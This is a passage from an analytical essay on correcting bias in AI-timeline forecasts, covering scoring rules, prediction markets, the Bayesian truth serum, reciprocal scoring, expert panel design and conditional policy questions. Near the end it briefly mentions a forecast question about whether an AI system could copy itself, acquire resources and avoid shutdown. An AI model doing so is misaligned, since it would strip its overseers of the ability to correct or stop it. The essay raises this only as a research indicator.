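| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large investors in effect treated each positive or neutral recommendation as one level lower, and discounted positive ones further if the analyst's bank had ties to the company. Small investors ignored ties when the advice was positive. They may not have known about the ties, but that doesn't explain why they also failed to allow for how rarely analysts recommended selling. Over a year, a portfolio that took recommendations at face value did 17.8% worse than the market if the analysts had ties, and 4.5% worse if they didn't.

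Recommendations from analysts with ties became more favourable as more analysts covered a stock, so competition didn't reduce their bias. If AI forecasters behave similarly, we can't expect those with a strategy to promote to correct each other just because there are more of them.

Readers of AI timelines can borrow a method from large investors, who paid attention to changes in a stock recommendation as well as to the recommendation itself. Unlike those investors, they don't have thousands of past forecasts on a standard scale, and they can't soon find out how each forecast turned out.

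### Judging the speaker or the argument

A reader could reasonably object that adjusting a forecast for who made it attacks the speaker and ignores the argument. A good argument for AGI by 2031 is equally good whether it comes from an investor, a campaigner or someone with no stake in the subject.

A likelihood ratio discounts testimony, which the listener has to take on trust. If an executive says "I've seen our internal results, and AGI is three years away", the listener is relying mostly on the executive's honesty and judgement. If the executive publishes a model with its data and assumptions, readers can check it directly instead. For example, the flaws that titotal found in the *AI 2027* models would have been just as serious if the authors had wanted AGI to be far away.

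Many published models rely partly on claims that readers must take on trust. METR's assessment of Anthropic relies on evidence that the company redacted, and Kokotajlo's forecast relied partly on his impression of a new AI model. A reader can check the calculation, discount only the inputs that depend on trust, and rerun the model with different values for them. The author's stake hardly matters if the date stays near 2031 for every reasonable value, but if the date moves to 2045, the forecast depends mostly on the author's judgement.

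A forecaster may have chosen a model because of the date it gives, and checking the model won't reveal this. For example, a forecaster might build five models, get median dates of 2029, 2032, 2036, 2041 and 2050, and publish only the one that gives 2029. The reader should therefore look for other models of the same question, preferably by people who favour a different strategy.

### Discounting only opponents, and correcting twice

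It is best to decide how much to discount a forecaster before hearing the forecast, because a reader can find a motive for almost any forecast, whether it gives an early date or a late one.

Suppose a reader who sees a 30% chance of AGI by 2031 hears from two advocates with equal stakes. One says AGI will arrive by then, the other says it will arrive later, and each forecast deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The two forecasts cancel out, so the reader should stay at 30%. But a reader who favours a pause might treat the first advocate as a neutral source, with a ratio of 3.5, and discount only the second. That reader would end at 50%. A reader who opposes a pause might do the reverse and end at 16%. These two readers would disagree by 34 percentage points, despite starting with the same belief and hearing the same forecasts.

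A simple check is to imagine that the two advocates had swapped forecasts and ask whether the same ratios would still seem fair. The ratios can differ, because one advocate may have a larger stake or a worse record, but the difference shouldn't depend on which side the reader prefers.

A subtler mistake is to correct twice for the same bias. The 1.4 ratio for builders' schedules comes from comparing their predictions with what happened, so it already includes both honest optimism and any exaggeration for investors. A reader who multiplies by 1.4 for delays, and by another 1.4 because the company is raising money, gets 5.9 years instead of 4.2 and moves the date from early 2031 to late 2032. A second correction makes sense only if this company has a larger stake than the builders in the reference class did, and it should cover only the difference.

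Someone else may also have already corrected for the bias. A company's engineers might have added time for delays before announcing their three-year forecast, and the users of a forecasting website have probably discounted the companies' claims before making their own forecasts. Adding another two years to correct for hype would then replace one bias with another.

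## Asking for forecasts in ways that separate belief from agenda

The corrections so far apply to published forecasts. An organiser collecting new forecasts can prevent some of the bias by choosing whom to ask and how. Payment and anonymity mainly discourage strategic statements, and careful sampling reduces selection effects. Sincere bias is much harder to reduce, because the forecaster is already trying to give the right answer.

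### Paying for accuracy

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect the best score if they report what they believe. Many obvious payment schemes lack this property. Suppose an organiser pays $100 times the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance would expect to earn $58 by reporting 30%, but $70 by reporting 0%.

The usual solution is a quadratic rule, which bases the penalty on the square of the error:

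payment = $100 × (1 − error²)

The error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows what someone who believes the probability is 30% would earn.

| Stated probability | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $70 |
| 30% | $51 | $91 | $79 |
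| 40% | $64 | $84 | $78 |
| 60% | $84 | $64 | $70 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 | $30 |

Honesty pays best whatever the forecaster believes. If *p* is the belief and *r* the stated probability, the expected payment works out as:

$100 × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²]

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when *r* equals *p*.

The rule's weakness is that it penalises small exaggerations only lightly. By the same formula, exaggerating by 30 percentage points costs $9 on average, but exaggerating by 10 costs only $1. Suppose a forecaster gains 20 cents for each point they add to a published forecast. They will do best by adding 10 points, which gains them $2 and costs them $1. If the organiser raises the maximum payment to $1,000, the most profitable exaggeration falls to one point. But to limit an executive who gains $1,000 per point to a one-point exaggeration, the organiser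 would have to offer $5 million. It is much cheaper to reduce what the executive gains, for example by not publishing who gave which forecast.

Organisers can also score dates in a way that rewards honest forecasts. For a median date, they apply the same penalty for each year that the forecast is too early or too late. For a date by which the forecaster sees a 25% chance of the event, they make the penalty per year three times as large if the forecast is too late. Moving this date a year later then adds three units of penalty with 25% probability and removes one unit with 75% probability. The expected penalty stays the same, so the forecaster has no reason to move the date. Murphy and colleagues use a rule of this kind for dates, and the quadratic rule for probabilities, in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

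People who dislike risk may still move their answers towards 50%, because this makes the two possible payments more equal. Schwardmann and colleagues dealt with this in their debating experiment by paying participants in chances to win a fixed prize. In theory this works for any attitude to risk, though they note that researchers still disagree about whether it works in practice.

Giving a prize only to the most accurate forecaster can undo all this. If 99 people say 30% and the hundredth agrees with them, that person has a 1% chance of the prize by also saying 30%, but a 70% chance by saying 29%, because they will beat everyone if the event doesn't happen. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. An organiser should therefore pay each person according to their own score.

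### What payment did to partisan answers

Two experiments published in 2015 tested whether Americans believe the partisan answers they give to factual questions. John Bullock and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans questions such as how the economy had done under different presidents. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna likewise found that payment reduced partisan differences in answers about the economy, as did an on-screen appeal to answer accurately, which costs nothing.

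Many of the partisans therefore seem to have been cheering for their side, which is a kind of strategic statement, although they had little to gain from it but satisfaction. The "don't know" result also suggests that some had no firm belief to report. An AI forecaster who confidently says "2029" may likewise have only a vague idea, and a survey should make it easy to say so.

Later researchers have been more cautious. Adam Berinsky has argued that paid respondents may give the answer they think the researchers consider correct. In his experiments, he also found little sign that people endorse political rumours they don't believe. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found that considerable partisan gaps remained even with payment. If payment reduces a gap from 20 points to 8, the remaining 8 might reflect sincere disagreement, or the payment might have been too small.

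Paying forecasters for accuracy does little to reduce sincere bias because someone who truly expects AGI in 2029 also expects to earn the most by saying 2029. It helps only if it makes people think harder and change their minds, and in the debating experiment a prize ten times larger did not change the bias about facts. Payment also does nothing to correct selection bias, since a survey of only AI founders still collects only founders' forecasts.

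### Questions that resolve soon

A forecaster who predicts AGI in 2050 can't collect an accuracy payment for decades, and by then the organiser may no longer exist. The organiser can instead ask about events in the next year or two that bear on AGI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* choosing early indicators that are closely related to the distant outcome but not to each other, so that each adds information.

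The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes questions of this kind. In the survey that closed in May 2026, the Institute asked what METR's time horizon for software tasks, at an 80% success rate, would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already close to both medians, with more than seven months left in the year.

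In Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a participant in the tournaments that first identified superforecasters estimates that it takes about 100 such questions to tell accurate people from lucky ones. At the panel's rate of five or six a month, asking that many would take about a year and a half, and scoring them would take longer.

A strategic forecaster could answer the short-term questions honestly, collect the money and still exaggerate about AGI. One way to make this harder is to ask how the two are connected. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 40% chance of completing month-long software projects by the end of 2028. They put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60% if this happens and 25% if it doesn't. Their overall probability should then be:

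0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 25% = 39%

If the same person's headline forecast is 60%, their numbers are inconsistent. This may be a mistake, so the organiser should ask them to reconcile the numbers before suspecting an agenda. Their answers also imply that they should raise their forecast towards 60% if the projects succeed, and they should explain why if they don't. These checks can expose sincere bias as well as strategy, but a careful forecaster can give biased answers that are consistent with each other.

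### Bets and prediction markets

A bet makes it expensive to give a forecast you don't believe, provided the stake is larger than what you gain from the publicity. With bets about AGI, though, money may be worth much less to the winner after AGI arrives, or nothing if its arrival is a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Caplan dealt with this in their bet on the end of the world. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still here in 2030.

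The price in a prediction market serves as a rough probability. A market can reduce the influence of individual strategic statements, since anyone who spots a mispriced forecast can profit by correcting it. But it doesn't correct a bias shared by the traders who put in most of the money. Traders also choose whether to take part, so their views may not be representative.

Long waits also distort prices. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2040 if AGI has arrived by then, and traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar received 14 years from now is worth about 51 cents today, so a trader who gives AGI an 80% chance should pay no more than about 40 cents. Someone who reads that price as a probability would infer a chance of only about 40%. A market can avoid this by paying interest on the money it holds.

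The evidence on deliberate manipulation is mixed. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran a laboratory market in 2006 in which some traders had an incentive to push the price up. The other traders allowed for this, and the price was no less accurate. In the 2012 American presidential election, one trader on the site Intrade accounted for about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the final two weeks, and lost nearly $4 million. Meanwhile, Barack Obama's price stayed lower on Intrade than on a rival exchange. The public doesn't know whether the trader wanted to influence the campaign or just expected Romney to win.

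In a more recent and less reassuring field experiment, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed random bets in 817 online markets. They could still see the effect on prices 60 days later, though it had partly faded. Markets with more traders were harder to move.

AGI markets are easy to manipulate because they are often small. Many sites use an automated trader that always offers a price. If it follows a common logarithmic formula and can lose at most about $700, a manipulator who pushes the probability from a correct 20% to 50% loses $193 on average. An AI company trying to raise billions could easily afford this. Other traders can expect to make the same $193 by pushing the price back, but for a question about 2040 they may have to wait 14 years to collect.

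### The Bayesian truth serum

Some methods pay people without waiting for the outcome. The best known, the Bayesian truth serum, comes from *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004). Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, so people with unusual opinions have no reason to pretend to agree with the majority.

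The score has two parts:

score = ln(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share) + sum over all answers of [actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean. The first part rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions of how the group will answer.

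Suppose the question is whether AGI will arrive by 2035. The group predicts that 25% will say yes, and 40% do. For the first part, each person who said yes gets ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each person who said no gets ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Yes scores higher even though most people said no. For the second part, someone who predicted 40% yes gets zero, the best possible score, and someone who predicted 25% gets −0.05.

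Honesty should be the best strategy because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who expects AGI by 2035 will usually think this opinion is more common than a doubter does. They should therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common it is, which makes "yes" the better answer for them. For the same reason, a doubter should expect "no" to be the better answer.

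This argument requires a large group whose members start with the same assumptions about how opinions vary and expect each other to be honest. AI forecasters may not meet those conditions. People at an AI company and people at a university could have quite different ideas of what "most experts" think, even before they consider their own opinions.

The method can also reward a coordinated campaign. Suppose only 25% of the group sincerely expect AGI by 2035, and everyone predicts this correctly. If another 15% secretly agree to say yes, the share saying yes is again 40%, and each of the colluders scores 0.47 for a false answer. The organiser can't tell this from the honest case, because the numbers are identical.

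Even when the truth serum works, it corrects only for strategic statements, because a sincerely biased group will honestly report its biased beliefs. The method is also hard to explain to participants, who have to trust that honest answers score better. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which the truth serum made answers to online surveys more honest. Lehmann (2024) reviewed methods that need no known outcome and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

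### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose a simpler method. The organiser divides people with strong forecasting records into two teams, asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and pays more for closer predictions. If everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, the best way to match its answer is to look for the truth too. The organiser can pay people within days, even for forecasts about 2050.

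In their first study, the researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group that wasn't rewarded for accuracy. In the second study, teams of superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and they reached similar conclusions. These results are encouraging, but only the first study could check forecasts against known answers, and neither tested forecasts decades ahead.

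The method can fail if people agree on a lazy answer. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could win by all saying zero, all repeating a figure from a quick search, or all doing careful research. The researchers' solution requires everyone to know that at least one participant will do careful work regardless, and to expect careful people to reach the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for AGI, since forecasters with excellent records disagree by decades.

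Private information causes another problem, because a forecaster who knows something important will ignore it if the other team probably doesn't know it. The researchers point out that large teams reduce this risk. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But an AI company's unreleased results are much harder to find. If each person has a 0.5% chance of knowing about them, there is a 78% chance that nobody on the team does.

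The most serious failure occurs when forecasters expect the other team to be biased. In the model that Karger and colleagues use to justify the method, each person submits a weighted average:

forecast = (*a* × own estimate + *b* × expected forecast of others) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is how much the person cares about being right and *b* is the size of the reward for matching others. If the person expects others to share their estimate, the two dates are the same and the weights don't matter. But suppose they believe 2045 and expect the other team to say 2033. With *a* = 1, they will submit about 2035 if *b* = 4 and about 2034 if *b* = 9.

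Using only superforecasters may not prevent this, despite their reputation for being unbiased. In the 2022 tournament, they badly underestimated AI progress. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded anyone who matched their low forecasts and penalised anyone who forecast the progress accurately. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception.

Reciprocal scoring can reduce strategic statements among people who trust each other's honesty, but it doesn't correct a sincere bias that both teams share. It is a poor choice for a panel of people with strong agendas, who have good reason to doubt each other. They could still use it to find out how well each side understands the other.

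### Choosing the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and surveys it roughly every month. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Experts earn $2,000 a year for completing every survey, plus prizes for accuracy.

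To avoid relying on whoever speaks up most, the Institute first drew up lists of people to invite from sources such as citation counts, conference papers and staff pages. It also asked invitees to suggest two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Asking for people they expected to disagree with is an easy way to look beyond one's own circle.

The people who answered still differed from those invited:

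| | Invited | Answered the first survey | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a leading AI company | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |

Reweighting gives less weight to answers from overrepresented groups. Suppose people with ties to effective altruism give AGI by 2035 a 40% chance on average, and everyone else gives it 20%. If the first group makes up 28% of respondents, the unweighted average is 25.6%. Reducing that group's weight to 14% lowers the average to 22.8%.

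In the actual panel, reweighting made little difference to the main results, which is some evidence that these imbalances didn't matter much. But reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured. The few employees of leading AI companies who answered may differ from colleagues who ignored the invitation, and if so, doubling the weight of their answers would make the problem worse.

Several panel members skip questions on which they have inside information. This is a sensible way to keep the panel fair when accuracy earns prizes, but it removes some of the best-informed answers.

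Asking the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell whether a group's average forecast changed because its members changed their minds or because its membership changed. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The average rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. New members can't explain this rise, because the Institute compared the same people at both dates. However, those who stayed may not be typical, since the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

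Organisers can also have a stake in the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The Institute isn't an AI company, but the panel's funders include Open Philanthropy, which has its own views on AI strategy. Publishing the questions, the invitation criteria and the results before reweighting lets others check whether this affected the forecasts.

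### Scorable questions and direct ones

The Institute wants questions it can score, but such questions sometimes fail to reveal what people believe. One example is the earlier question about how many panelists would call AI progress rapid in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows how far predictions about a panel can differ from beliefs about AI.

Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, but would also report it 20% of the time when it hadn't happened. The probability that the panel will report rapid progress is then:

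0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

This is 13 percentage points higher than the person's belief about AI, even though they answered honestly. The Institute asked for the expected share of panelists, which makes the answers even harder to interpret. At least one superforecaster misread the question, and others probably did too.

Ezra Karger of the Institute defended questions about the panel, arguing that if Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is useful to ask him what his peers will say and reward him for getting it right. titotal replied that a single question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. It would be better to ask about each separately, and titotal suggests adding a third question about how the panel would vote if progress really were rapid. Of these three questions, only the one asking for Bob's own view of AI can't be scored.

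The Institute's question about AGI has the same form, since it asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will argue about it for five years should answer 2040.

### Keeping the policy out of the forecast

Anonymity discourages strategic forecasts by reducing what people gain from them. An executive can't impress investors with a forecast that they can't attribute to the company. The organiser should still know who made each forecast, so that it can score them and compare people with different stakes. Anonymity is less useful if advocates care about the published average, because each one can still shift it slightly.

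It also helps to ask for the forecast before mentioning any policy, and to prevent people from changing it later. This could reduce both deliberate slanting and some sincere bias, but people who have campaigned for years will have their position in mind even before the survey mentions it.

Hiding which policy the forecast will inform may work better. Early dates can support racing or pausing, so an advocate who doesn't know how the organiser will use the answer may not know which way to exaggerate. Mixing questions about AGI with questions about electricity, drugs and driverless cars, as the Institute does, makes the purpose harder to guess.

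An organiser can test whether a policy stake affects forecasts by telling a random half of the panel that their forecasts will inform, say, a licensing law. If the halves differ by more than chance would explain, the stake is probably the cause. The test needs a large panel. If forecasters' median dates have a standard deviation of 12 years and each half has 100 people, it can reliably detect only differences of about five years or more.

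### Dates conditional on each policy

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different policies. This separates how fast the forecaster thinks AI could advance from what they think governments will do, whereas a single date combines the two. But asking what will happen if a policy is adopted can give misleading answers. Karger and colleagues use mask mandates as an example. A government is more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they think masks save lives.

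The same thing can happen with a pause on AI. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be on course for 2030 or 2045, and a pause would delay it by five years either way. Suppose also that governments would have a 60% chance of pausing in the fast case, because they would be alarmed, and a 10% chance in the slow one.

| | Chance that AI is on the fast course | Average date for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| If governments pause | 86% | 2037 |
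| If they don't | 31% | 2040 |

The pause appears to bring AGI forward by three years, even though it delays AGI by five years in every case. Markets that take bets on what will happen under each policy have the same problem. In *Mantic Monday 11/15* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he had missed this argument before.

The solution is to ask about a policy that starts immediately, with everything else as it is now. In the example, this gives an average of 2042 or 2043 with a pause and 2037 or 2038 without one. The organiser should ask for both dates and for the forecaster's ordinary forecast, which includes the chance that governments will adopt the policy later.

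Conditional questions make claims clearer, but they don't remove bias. A campaigner may sincerely overestimate how much a pause would delay AGI, and an executive may underestimate it. Nobody can fully score their answers, because nobody can observe what happens both with the pause and without it.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

An organiser can ask sincere people who disagree to work out why. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design the questions together, so neither side can choose only those that suit it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes one with 22 participants that followed up the 2022 tournament in April and May 2023. It concerned the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, not the date of AGI.

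The "concerned" participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read and discussed each other's arguments, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. By the end, neither group had moved substantially towards the other, and the median probability of an existential catastrophe was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

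One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction or other severe harm, such as making people very unhappy, within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Part of their disagreement was therefore about how soon severe harm might come.

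The journalist Dylan Matthews argues that the exercise would have changed people's minds more if they had disagreed because they lacked information or hadn't encountered other views. This seems right, and it suggests that the participants mostly believed what they said. But the result doesn't show which group was biased. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and opinions split almost entirely by profession, so selection or one group's better knowledge could explain the gap as well as bias could.

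Organisers can see from the small expected effect of the 2030 question that even a well-chosen short-term question may leave most of a long-term disagreement unresolved.

### A protocol for organisers

An organiser who wants to reduce all three problems could combine these methods as follows:

1. Define AGI precisely, and say in advance who will decide whether it has arrived.
2. Invite people by their role or record, not by their public statements about AI. Ask them to nominate people they disagree with, and privately record each person's employer, investments and campaigns.
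3. Promise not to publish who gave which forecast.
4. Ask everyone, alone and before any discussion, for probabilities of AGI by several dates. Include a "don't know" option, and don't say which policy the answers will inform.
5. Add questions that will resolve within two years, and ask how each answer would change the AGI forecast. Pay people for these under a proper scoring rule, according to their own score.
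6. Ask for dates with and without each policy, assuming it starts immediately.
7. Only then ask which policies people support.
8. Publish the results before and after reweighting, and separately for people with large and small stakes, unless a group is so small that this would identify someone.
9. Ask the same people again each year.

Step 4 doesn't involve payment, because no payment scheme can yet reliably reward honest answers about a distant date. An organiser could add reciprocal scoring as an experiment, but should keep the direct forecast as the main result.

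Several signs would suggest that the process is failing:

- People's written explanations show that they have interpreted a question differently. The Institute dropped a question about AI in schools for this reason.
- Headline forecasts repeatedly differ from what people's other answers imply, always in the direction that suits their strategy.
- Forecasters don't change their AGI dates after events that they had said would change them.
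- People who know which policy the forecast will inform give different dates from people who don't.
- One group stops answering, or hardly answers at all.
- Forecasts agree closely when people are rewarded for matching each other, but not when they answer directly.
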